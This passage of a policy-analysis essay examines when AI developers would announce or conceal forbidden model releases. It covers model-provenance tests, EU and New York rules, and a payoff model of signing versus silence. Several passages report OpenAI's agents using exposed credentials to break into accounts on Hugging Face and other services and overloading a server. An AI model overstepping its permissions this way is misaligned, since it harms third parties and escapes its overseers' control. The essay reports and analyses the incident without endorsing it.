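The chance was probably much higher than that by the time OpenAI went public. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI, after its own investigation, asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them. OpenAI discovered from that conversation that it was responsible, and Hugging Face must have learned nearly as much. From then on, OpenAI could have kept the attack secret only with Hugging Face's help. The case is therefore good evidence that a developer will admit an accident when the victim is about to find out, but it doesn't show much about what a developer would do if nobody else had noticed.

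The first admission was also incomplete. According to The Hacker News, OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the same incident, and a few more during other tests. The company did not name the services publicly, though it said it would keep notifying their owners. It deactivated the more capable of the two models involved and restricted researchers' access to it.

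### Tracing where a model came from

Others could check Mensch's statement that Miqu came from Llama 2. A developer who adapts an existing model usually changes it only slightly, because training from scratch costs far more, so the new model keeps many of the old one's traits. Researchers can look for these similarities in a model's answers or, if they have the weights, in its internal workings.

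Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, use only the answers. They give two models the same short, random prompts and record the first token (a word or part of a word) that each produces. The prompts avoid famous phrases that any model would complete in the same way. The similarity between the models is:

**μ = number of prompts with the same next token ÷ number of prompts**

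A high μ may only mean that the two models learned from similar text, so the researchers also measure how often the suspect model agrees with "control" models that are not its parents. They conclude that the suspect model derives from a particular parent only if it agrees with that parent significantly more often than with every control.

The test was tried on two collections of models from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of its positive findings that are right, and recall is the share of real derivations it finds.

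| Prompts per model | Models of 1–4 billion parameters: precision / recall | Models under 1 billion: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% / 81% | 95% / 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% / 86% | 94% / 68% |
| 2,000 | 98% / 89% | 92% / 77% |

Testing with more prompts identifies more of the real derivations but also produces more false alarms, because the test then detects similarities unrelated to descent. Precision also depends heavily on the controls. With only four, chosen at random, it fell to 55 percent for the larger models and below 10 percent for the smaller and more varied ones. People who linked Hunter Alpha to DeepSeek made a similar mistake by not checking how well the same clues fitted other Chinese developers.

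False matches also become more likely as the number of candidates grows. If a test wrongly links two unrelated models 5 percent of the time, and an investigator applies it separately to 50 unrelated candidates, the chance of at least one false match is about 92 percent (1 − 0.95⁵⁰, if the errors are independent). *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by considering all the candidates together. The method tests whether any candidate is too similar to the suspect model for chance to explain. If so, it sets aside the most similar one and repeats the test on the rest, until no candidate stands out. In trials with 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors, it found both in 96 percent of cases and returned 2.1 models on average, so it rarely included an unrelated model.

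Tests that use a model's internal workings can be more powerful, but some have performed very badly. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods, including its own, TrFP, on 56 models from seven families. TrFP measures how much each layer of a model changes the information passing through it.

| Method | Related pairs it missed | Unrelated pairs it wrongly linked |
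|---|---|---|
| PCS | 8.3% | 0% |
| ICS | 6.1% | 0% |
| REEF | 0% | 100% |
| CREF | 0% | 97.9% |
| AttnDiff | 0% | 71.4% |
| TrFP | 0% | 0% |

REEF, CREF and AttnDiff compare the internal patterns that models form when they read the same text. Tang and colleagues found that seven unrelated models had fairly similar patterns, and that the similarity fell sharply when the trained weights were replaced with random ones. Training on similar data evidently makes models alike even when none descends from another.

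The table is somewhat unfair to these three methods, because Tang and colleagues applied the same cutoff of 0.5 to all six. REEF gave unrelated pairs an average score of 0.73 and related pairs 0.89, so a higher cutoff would have removed many false alarms. It could not have removed them all without missing related pairs, because one model scored higher with an unrelated model than with its sibling. Qiu and colleagues also found that REEF raised more false alarms as the number of candidates grew.

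TrFP's perfect score also warrants some caution, because its inventors ran the comparison and the 672 unrelated pairs come from just seven families, which form only 21 combinations of two. If all pairs from the same two families tend to give the same result, the experiment is closer to 21 trials than to 672. A method that wrongly linked one combination in ten would still have about an 11 percent chance of getting all 21 right.

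There is strong evidence that Miqu derives from the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues confirmed this in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) by comparing the weights of models with the Llama 2 architecture. They calculated a p-value for each pair, which is the probability of finding so much similarity if the two models had been trained independently. The p-values were extremely small for all 69 related pairs.

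These tests can link a model to its ancestor, but they would not identify the employee who uploaded it, which is usually what an investigator wants to know. When LLaMA leaked, people knew the weights were Meta's but not who had posted them. A model trained from scratch has no ancestor, so the tests could rule out suspected parent models but could not identify the developer.

The published error rates also come from favourable conditions. The two studies that rely on answers used models of at most four billion parameters, while Hunter Alpha had about a trillion. Nikolić and colleagues assume that nobody has tried to disguise the model, and leave that possibility to later work. Courts and regulators should therefore treat a match as a strong lead that needs other evidence.

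### Makers and leakers

| Case | Rule or norm | Did the actor break it? | Who disclosed the act |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea's 2006 test | Non-Proliferation Treaty; 2005 promise to disarm | Treaty disputed; promise yes | North Korea, before and after |
| Israel's arsenal | None binding on Israel | No | A former technician |
| Edited twins | Chinese medical rules and law | Yes | A journalist, then He |
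| GPT-4chan | 4chan's ban on automated posting | Yes, by running the bots | Kilcher |
| LLaMA leak | Meta's licence | Yes | Visible at once; the leaker never came forward |
| Miqu leak | The customer's terms of access | Almost certainly | Mistral, blaming a customer's employee |
| Hunter Alpha and Pony Alpha | None | No | Xiaomi and Zhipu AI |
| Hugging Face attack | Laws against computer intrusion | Unauthorized access, apparently without intent | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |

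Whether these actors broke a rule does not explain which of them came forward and which hid. North Korea, He Jiankui and Yannic Kilcher each broke one and announced what they had done. Israel broke none but has kept quiet for decades, and Xiaomi and Zhipu AI, which also broke none, hid at first.

A better dividing line is whether the actor made the thing itself. North Korea, He, Kilcher, Xiaomi and Zhipu AI all did, and wanted recognition for it. The people who leaked LLaMA and Miqu had only copied someone else's work. Most of the admiration for a leaked model goes to the company that trained it, so the leaker gets little credit and could lose a job or be sued. Israel is the exception among the makers, and it already gets most of the benefit of an announcement without making one.

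This pattern is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of famous cases, and with so few it is easy to find some feature that sorts them. The cases also became famous for reasons connected with disclosure. He Jiankui's experiment, for example, is well known because he publicized it.

### The cases nobody knows about

The selection problem that inflates claim rates in the attack databases is worse for technical breaches. An unclaimed bombing still leaves physical damage and gets recorded in the database, but if a scientist edits an embryo and tells nobody, there may be no sign that anything happened.

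Suppose actors announce 20 percent of all breaches and outsiders eventually discover some fraction of the rest. The share of known breaches that the actors announced depends heavily on that fraction.

| Hidden breaches that outsiders discover | Announced share of known breaches |
|---|---|
| All | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| One in four | 50% |
| One in ten | 71% |
| None | 100% |

The numbers are invented, but they show how people who came forward could make up most known cases even if most people hide their breaches. Working out the true share who come forward also requires an estimate of how many breaches go undiscovered.

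The size of this bias depends on the kind of act. Publishing a model's weights is hard to hide because people have to be able to find the files, although the publisher can stay anonymous. The bias is much greater for acts that can be done in private, such as passing weights to a buyer or running a forbidden model inside a company. Even a public release can conceal a breach if a developer presents an adapted model as its own work. Qiu and colleagues mention reports that cast doubt on the origins of several supposedly independent models.

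Secrets sometimes come out because the people keeping them decide to talk. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk told parliament about them in 1993. OpenAI's agents had been misusing the Artifactory server since May 2026, and in early July they overloaded it and caused an outage. Willison's timeline of those weeks relies on a talk OpenAI gave in August, after the attack on Hugging Face had drawn public attention to the agents. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might never have heard about the misuse or the outage.

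## When an AI developer would announce a forbidden release

A release is forbidden only if a law, treaty, licence or official order prohibits it. At the end of 2026, few rules in the EU or the United States prohibited a release in advance. Officials could stop some models, but they usually had to act against each one individually. A developer therefore has no breach to announce or hide unless it defies an order, breaks a contract or skips a legal duty.

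### What the rules prohibit

The EU's AI Act contains the broadest power to stop a release. *Article 93* (European Commission) lets the Commission request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it "where necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce the Act against such providers since 2 August 2026, and a provider that ignores a request risks a fine. The maximum is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September, when a journalist asked about the incidents with OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases".

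The EU AI Act doesn't require general-purpose models to get approval before release, so publishing a powerful one is legal by default. The Commission's first formal step was to send binding requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In late November, the Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic for details of their safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

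The EU bans one narrow class of AI systems outright. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may put on the EU market any system that generates child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, so releasing one is an immediate breach. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of turnover.

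New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act gives the state no power to block or recall a model. Under the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a developer with annual revenue above $500 million may not deploy a frontier model (one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations) in the state without filing a statement identifying itself and its owners. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1 percent of the $500 million threshold.

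Releasing a frontier model anonymously would also breach the RAISE Act, which requires any frontier developer, large or small, to publish a report on its own website by the time it deploys a new frontier model. Anonymous test releases like Hunter Alpha might be exempt, because the definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model. Only large developers face the civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, so a small developer that published a frontier model anonymously would apparently break the law without risking those fines.

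The US government has already taken a released model off the market. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The order came in a letter that arrived at 5:21 pm and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers and announced this the same day. The department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*).

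The order's legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the department treated access to a model as an export of technology, although someone who types a prompt never sees the weights or the code. Handing over the weights would more likely count as an export. But the export rules exempt software that is already widely disseminated, and Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* notes that open-weight models have so far escaped export licensing because nobody can contain them once they are published. A developer that publishes its weights before the government acts may therefore avoid the rule that could have stopped the release.

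Broader US powers exist only as proposals.

- A 2025 Senate bill would make developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.
- A Senate draft from September 2026 would let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports.
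- The FRONTIER Act would require safety plans, incident reports and outside audits, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes. One of its sponsors was still rewriting it in late November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.
- Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions bipartisan interest in mandatory kill switches and in bans on superintelligence.

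The EU is seeking a global AI pact, and Canada has proposed a Technology Stability Board for AI. Neither existed in late November, so a state-backed laboratory had no international limits of this kind to break.

For now, the most common kind of forbidden release is a breach of a licence or an employment contract, as in the leaks of LLaMA and Miqu. If lawmakers adopt the stronger proposals, more releases will defy the state, and this will attract people who want to be seen defying it.

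### Credit, spread and a cause

There is little direct evidence on how developers would choose between announcing and hiding a breach. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) groups cyber attackers by motive into states, criminals, terrorists, political hackers, thrill seekers and insiders, and warns that one organization can fit several categories. Developers can also be grouped by motive, but predictions about what each type would do rest mostly on analogy.

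A prestige seeker wants colleagues, users or investors to know who built the model. Ideologues are harder to predict because they can want different things. One who believes that everybody should have access to powerful AI succeeds when people copy the files, whether or not he signs them. Another may want to show that the ban is unjust or unenforceable, or to recruit others to the cause. He has to put a name to the release, because an anonymous upload looks much like an ordinary leak and leaves nobody to argue the case.

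Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, was closer to the second kind. In 1991 he released the encryption program PGP under his own name, and it soon spread abroad. US prosecutors investigated for three years whether he had broken arms export law, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. The investigation made him a hero to many privacy advocates.

The simple model of the choice shows how much the motive matters. Announcing is better than silence if R(1 − gq) is greater than (1 − q)S. As an invented example, suppose the punishment S is 5, the chance q that others identify a silent developer is 0.3, and a developer identified by others gets half the credit (g = 0.5).

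| | Prestige seeker (R = 6) | Ideologue who wants spread (R = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lost through silence | 5.1 | 0.85 |
| Punishment avoided through silence | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Total from announcing | 1 | −4 |
| Average total from silence | −0.6 | −1.35 |
| Better choice | Announce | Silence |

The two developers face the same law and investigators, and differ only in how much credit is worth to them. With these numbers, a developer should announce if R is above about 4.1.

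The totals leave out what the spread of the model is worth to the developer. That value doesn't affect the choice between announcing and staying silent, because the files spread either way, but it determines whether the ideologue releases the model. He doesn't publish if spread is worth less than 1.35 to him, but if it is worth 3, he publishes silently and comes out ahead by 1.65.

Changing the other quantities can reverse either choice.

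| Change | Prestige seeker | Ideologue who wants spread |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment rises from 5 to 8 | Silence (5.1 against 5.6) | Silence (0.85 against 5.6) |
| Punishment falls to 1 | Announce (5.1 against 0.7) | Announce (0.85 against 0.7) |
| Chance of identification rises to 0.9 | Announce (3.3 against 0.5) | Announce (0.55 against 0.5) |

A developer in a country that won't extradite him fits the second row, so even a little credit is enough reason to sign. Alexandra Elbakyan runs Sci-Hub, a website that gives away paywalled scientific papers, under her own name. In 2017 a US court ordered her to pay $15 million to the publisher Elsevier, but she lives outside the United States and the site stayed online. Moving abroad doesn't always reduce the punishment that much, because a developer who wants to work for a large American company or raise money from American investors still has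 a lot to lose.

Elbakyan and Zimmermann are also famous partly because they signed their work. People who quietly put forbidden files online leave much less of a record, so neither case shows that ideologues usually give their names.

### Pseudonyms and late claims

The inequality compares only two options, but a developer can also release a model under an invented name. A developer who does this can gain admiration, followers and even donations, but can't easily get a job, a university post or an investment without eventually revealing their identity.

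Let p be the share of the credit that a pseudonym earns. A pseudonym may also make identification more likely, because every post gives investigators more text and account records. Suppose p is 0.5 and the chance of identification rises from 0.3 to 0.5. A developer who is identified receives the full credit and the punishment. The prestige seeker's average total is then 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 2, compared with 1 from announcing under his real name. The ideologue's average is −1.75, a little worse than silence.

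A real name is better than a pseudonym only if:

**(1 − p)R > S**

The left side is the credit that only a real name can bring. The chance of being unmasked cancels out because the two options give the same result after unmasking. If p is 0.5, the prestige seeker would sign with his real name only if R were above 10. If p is 0.1, which might fit a scientist who wants a professorship, an R of 6 is just enough.

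The earlier result that R = 6 favours announcing therefore holds only when the alternative is silence. A pseudonym is probably the best choice for many hobbyists, because their friends and admirers already know them by an online name. He Jiankui would have gained very little from a pseudonym, since he wanted a journal to publish his paper.

A silent developer could also wait and claim the release after moving to a safe country or after the law changes. Suppose there is still a 30 percent chance that others identify him while he waits, with the same result as before. If they don't, the delay reduces the punishment from 5 to 1, and he gets 60 percent of the credit when he comes forward. The prestige seeker's average total is then 1.22, slightly better than announcing at once. If he would get only half the credit, the total falls to 0.8, which is worse than announcing at once. Credit for an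 AI model probably fades fast because newer models soon overtake it, and someone else may claim the release first.

A developer has more reason to delay claiming a model when it doesn't know how people will receive it. Xiaomi and Zhipu AI could watch their anonymous models succeed before naming themselves. By waiting after a forbidden release, a developer would also learn whether anybody had used the model to do serious harm. A late claim may therefore be a sign that the model was well received and did no serious harm, and the releases that nobody ever claims could include more of the disasters.

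Waiting to claim a release is fairly safe for a developer who prepares proof in advance. He can sign the files with a private cryptographic key without revealing his identity. Months later he can sign a statement with the same key, which an impostor who copied the weights would not have. Anyone can then check that the same key made both signatures.

### Developers who want something from a government

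A coercer might threaten to publish a dangerous model unless a government or company meets a demand. Once the coercer publishes the model, they lose that leverage, because they can't take the files back in return for a concession. To have any leverage after that, they have to hold something back, such as a more capable model, and persuade the target that the same person controls both.

The target therefore needs to recognize the coercer but doesn't need to know its legal name. The hackers who attacked Sony, for example, made demands under an invented name. For a developer, a private message signed with the same key as the published files would be enough. The target could also ask for answers from the unreleased model as proof that it exists.

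A coercer backed by a state might go further and deny the release in public while admitting it to the target. The Sons of Freedom experiment suggests that staying silent in public would leave many onlookers unsure while hardly affecting the target's beliefs. But a target government that prefers sanctions to concessions can publish the private threat and ask its allies for help.

### Firms and state-backed laboratories

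A large firm can't hide the way an individual can. Hundreds of people may know about an AI model, and the firm's engineers can report a breach anonymously to the EU's AI Office through a secure inbox. Help Net Security notes that the ordinary complaints tool, by contrast, requires identification. In the model, q is therefore often close to 1 for a firm that releases a forbidden product, which by itself would favour announcing.

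But a firm could also announce the release and deny that it was forbidden, which bombers can rarely do. Given the legal objections to the June export order, Anthropic might have kept its models running and argued in court that access was not an export, but it complied. North Korea made a similar argument about its nuclear test, saying it had left the treaty. Because so much of AI law is untested, a firm that breaks the rules seems more likely to release a model openly and then dispute the rules than to boast of the breach or hide it.

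Denying the release itself is riskier. According to Mondaq, the Commission can fine a provider that answers a formal request with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. New York's law prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A firm that publicly denied that a dangerous model was its own might break that rule, although a court would have to decide whether the denial counts as a statement about risk. Declining to comment in public breaks neither rule, so a cautious firm would say little publicly and answer formal requests accurately.

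These penalties matter only if someone can detect the lie. The AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves, according to an open letter that Uuk summarizes. The signatories want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, a firm's false denial may go undetected unless an insider reports it.

Blaming an employee is often more plausible than denying everything. Mistral's chief executive blamed a customer's employee for the Miqu leak. The New York law, in the State Senate's text, expressly leaves large developers free to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. But it also requires them to publish how they protect unreleased weights from transfer by insiders, and to comply with what they publish. A firm that blames an employee may therefore have to explain how that person got the weights out. It escapes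 responsibility for the decision to release them but may still be penalized for poor security.

An AI agent could be an even more convenient culprit, because it can't give interviews or contradict the firm that runs it in court. OpenAI's experience with Hugging Face also makes the excuse believable. If a firm says its agent published a model's weights without being told to, that may be true. But managers could also have given the agent broad permissions and a goal that made the release likely, or invented the story afterwards. To find out, outsiders would need the agent's instructions, its permissions and a record of its actions, all of which the firm controls.

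The firm's reaction could provide some evidence of whether the release was an accident. If it was, the firm has reason to warn others, ask websites to remove the files and cut off the agent's access as soon as it finds out. A firm that welcomes the publicity for two days before calling the release unauthorized deserves more suspicion. As in the Taliban's case, punishing the culprit is better evidence than a denial, but a firm gives up much less by switching off an agent than an armed group does by imprisoning a fighter.

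The firm might not have to report the release to the New York authorities. Under the RAISE Act, unauthorized access to weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. An agent's deception of its developer counts only if it evades the developer's controls outside a test and materially increases catastrophic risk. A quiet leak by an agent that simply had too many permissions seems to fall outside both definitions.

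A government that backs a laboratory may want credit for a model that shows its country has caught up, but not blame for breaking an agreement. It could let the laboratory announce the model and deny any part in the decision. The experiments on proxies suggest this would reduce the blame the government receives, at least from the US public. The government can also protect the laboratory's staff from foreign courts, which lowers S for them and makes a signed release more likely.

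### What changes once someone announces

Investigators usually have to work out who was responsible, but they can learn this from a credible announcement. They then face the harder questions of whether the claim is true, whether anyone can reach the claimant, and what punishing him would achieve.

Someone who proves that they released an AI model may not have made it. Holding the signing key shows that the claimant controlled the original upload, but a thief could have uploaded a stolen model. Someone who trained the model should also have versions saved earlier in training and records of the data. Comparing the model with other companies' models can then show whether it was adapted from one of them. A claimant with the key but no training records is more likely to have leaked the model than to have made it.

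Knowing for certain who announced a forbidden release has little practical value if that person is in an uncooperative country, because a court order against them may never take effect. Authorities can still pressure the companies that host the files, provide computing power or process donations. A firm with European customers is much easier to reach, because the European Commission can threaten its revenue wherever its headquarters are.

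Finding the developer also can't undo the release. In May 2013 Cody Wilson's group, Defense Distributed, published files for a plastic pistol that anyone with a 3D printer could make. Within days the US State Department ordered him to take them down, and he did, but people had already downloaded them more than 100,000 times, and copies stayed online. The authorities knew from the start who was responsible, but that didn't stop the files from spreading. Model weights are larger files but just as easy to copy.

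Withdrawing a model works better when the developer has not published its weights. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 for every customer because the model ran on servers under its control. A recall under the AI Act should work the same way for other models with unpublished weights, but if the weights had been published, it could at most remove the official copies.

Deterrence therefore has to work before the release, and what deters a developer depends on whether he would announce. In the worked example the prestige seeker who plans to sign gets R − S, so only a punishment above 6 deters him. Better tracing makes no difference to him. The silent ideologue who values spread at 3 isn't deterred until the punishment exceeds 10.5, because he has a 70 percent chance of avoiding it. If tracing raises the chance of identification from 0.3 to 0.6, a punishment of 5.5 is enough. (These figures leave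 pseudonyms aside. With one, the prestige seeker isn't deterred until the punishment exceeds 9.)

Other developers also learn from how a forbidden release is handled. If someone signs one and goes unpunished, others can conclude that the punishment is lower than they thought, and in the example, lower punishment favours both releasing and signing. An unclaimed release that investigators never solve suggests that q is low, which encourages silent releases. An unpunished open breach may damage a rule's authority more than an unsolved one, because the public can see both who broke the rule and that nothing happened to them.

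Punishing the claimant can also backfire, because a trial provides an audience for someone who wants to challenge the ban. Suppose an ideologue values the publicity from a prosecution at 4 and the punishment at -5. His effective punishment is only 1, and he should announce even with R = 1. If he values the publicity at more than 5, prosecution attracts him. A prestige seeker who wants a career would probably find the same trial ruinous.

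Authorities could reduce this effect with less dramatic penalties, such as fines or a ban on government contracts. They should also avoid punishing a release more heavily because the developer announced it. If announcing added 2 to the punishment, the prestige seeker's total would fall from 1 to −1, and he would do better to stay silent. The authorities would then lose a witness who knows how the model was trained and which safeguards it lacks. That knowledge would help people defend against the model even if nobody could withdraw it from circulation.

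### Where the comparison with terrorism fails

| Point of comparison | Armed attack | Forbidden AI release | Does the finding about claims transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of harm | Usually the means of sending a message | Usually unwanted, or left to other people | Partly |
| When the harm is known | Usually within days | Possibly months later | Poorly |
| Visibility | Usually obvious | Obvious for published weights, not for private transfers | Only for published weights |
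| Ability to hide | Groups operate in secret | Individuals can hide, large firms mostly can't | Mainly for individuals |
| Leaders and subordinates | Leaders disown fighters | Firms can disown employees or agents | Fairly well |
| Number of acts | Often hundreds per group | Probably one or two per developer | Claim rates don't |
| Legal status | Nearly always a crime | Often disputed | Poorly |

The timing of harm may matter most. An armed group usually knows roughly whom it has killed when it decides whether to claim an attack. The insurgents who shot down Flight 17 over Ukraine boasted before they knew whom they had killed, and then had to deny it. A developer who signs a forbidden release can never know whom it will harm. The model might do no harm, or a stranger might use it in a lethal attack a year later. He can't withdraw his name by then, and the punishment could grow with every misuse.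 A careful developer should therefore be more reluctant to sign than the example with a fixed S suggests.

The distance between the release and the harm can also make a release easier to claim. Terrorist leaders seem reluctant to claim attacks on civilians because the claim connects them directly with the victims. A developer can take credit for the model and blame whoever misused it for the harm. There are usually no victims yet when he decides whether to sign the release, so he may have little fear of disgusting supporters.

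Some findings about armed groups apply better to AI developers because they depend less on violence. New groups claim more of their attacks than established ones, and an unknown laboratory has the same need for recognition. A famous laboratory might get much of the credit from rumours alone, as DeepSeek briefly did for a model it hadn't made. Evidence that competition makes armed groups claim more attacks is inconsistent, so it is a poor basis for predicting that competition would lead laboratories to sign their releases.

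The claim rate for terrorist attacks is almost no help in estimating what share of forbidden releases developers would announce. It is an average over thousands of bombings by groups that had reasons to fear both soldiers and their own supporters. Forbidden releases will be few, and the people behind them will range from teenagers with stolen files to companies with legal departments. Even if the first five developers all announced their releases, investigators would learn mainly about those five, and nothing about models sold privately.
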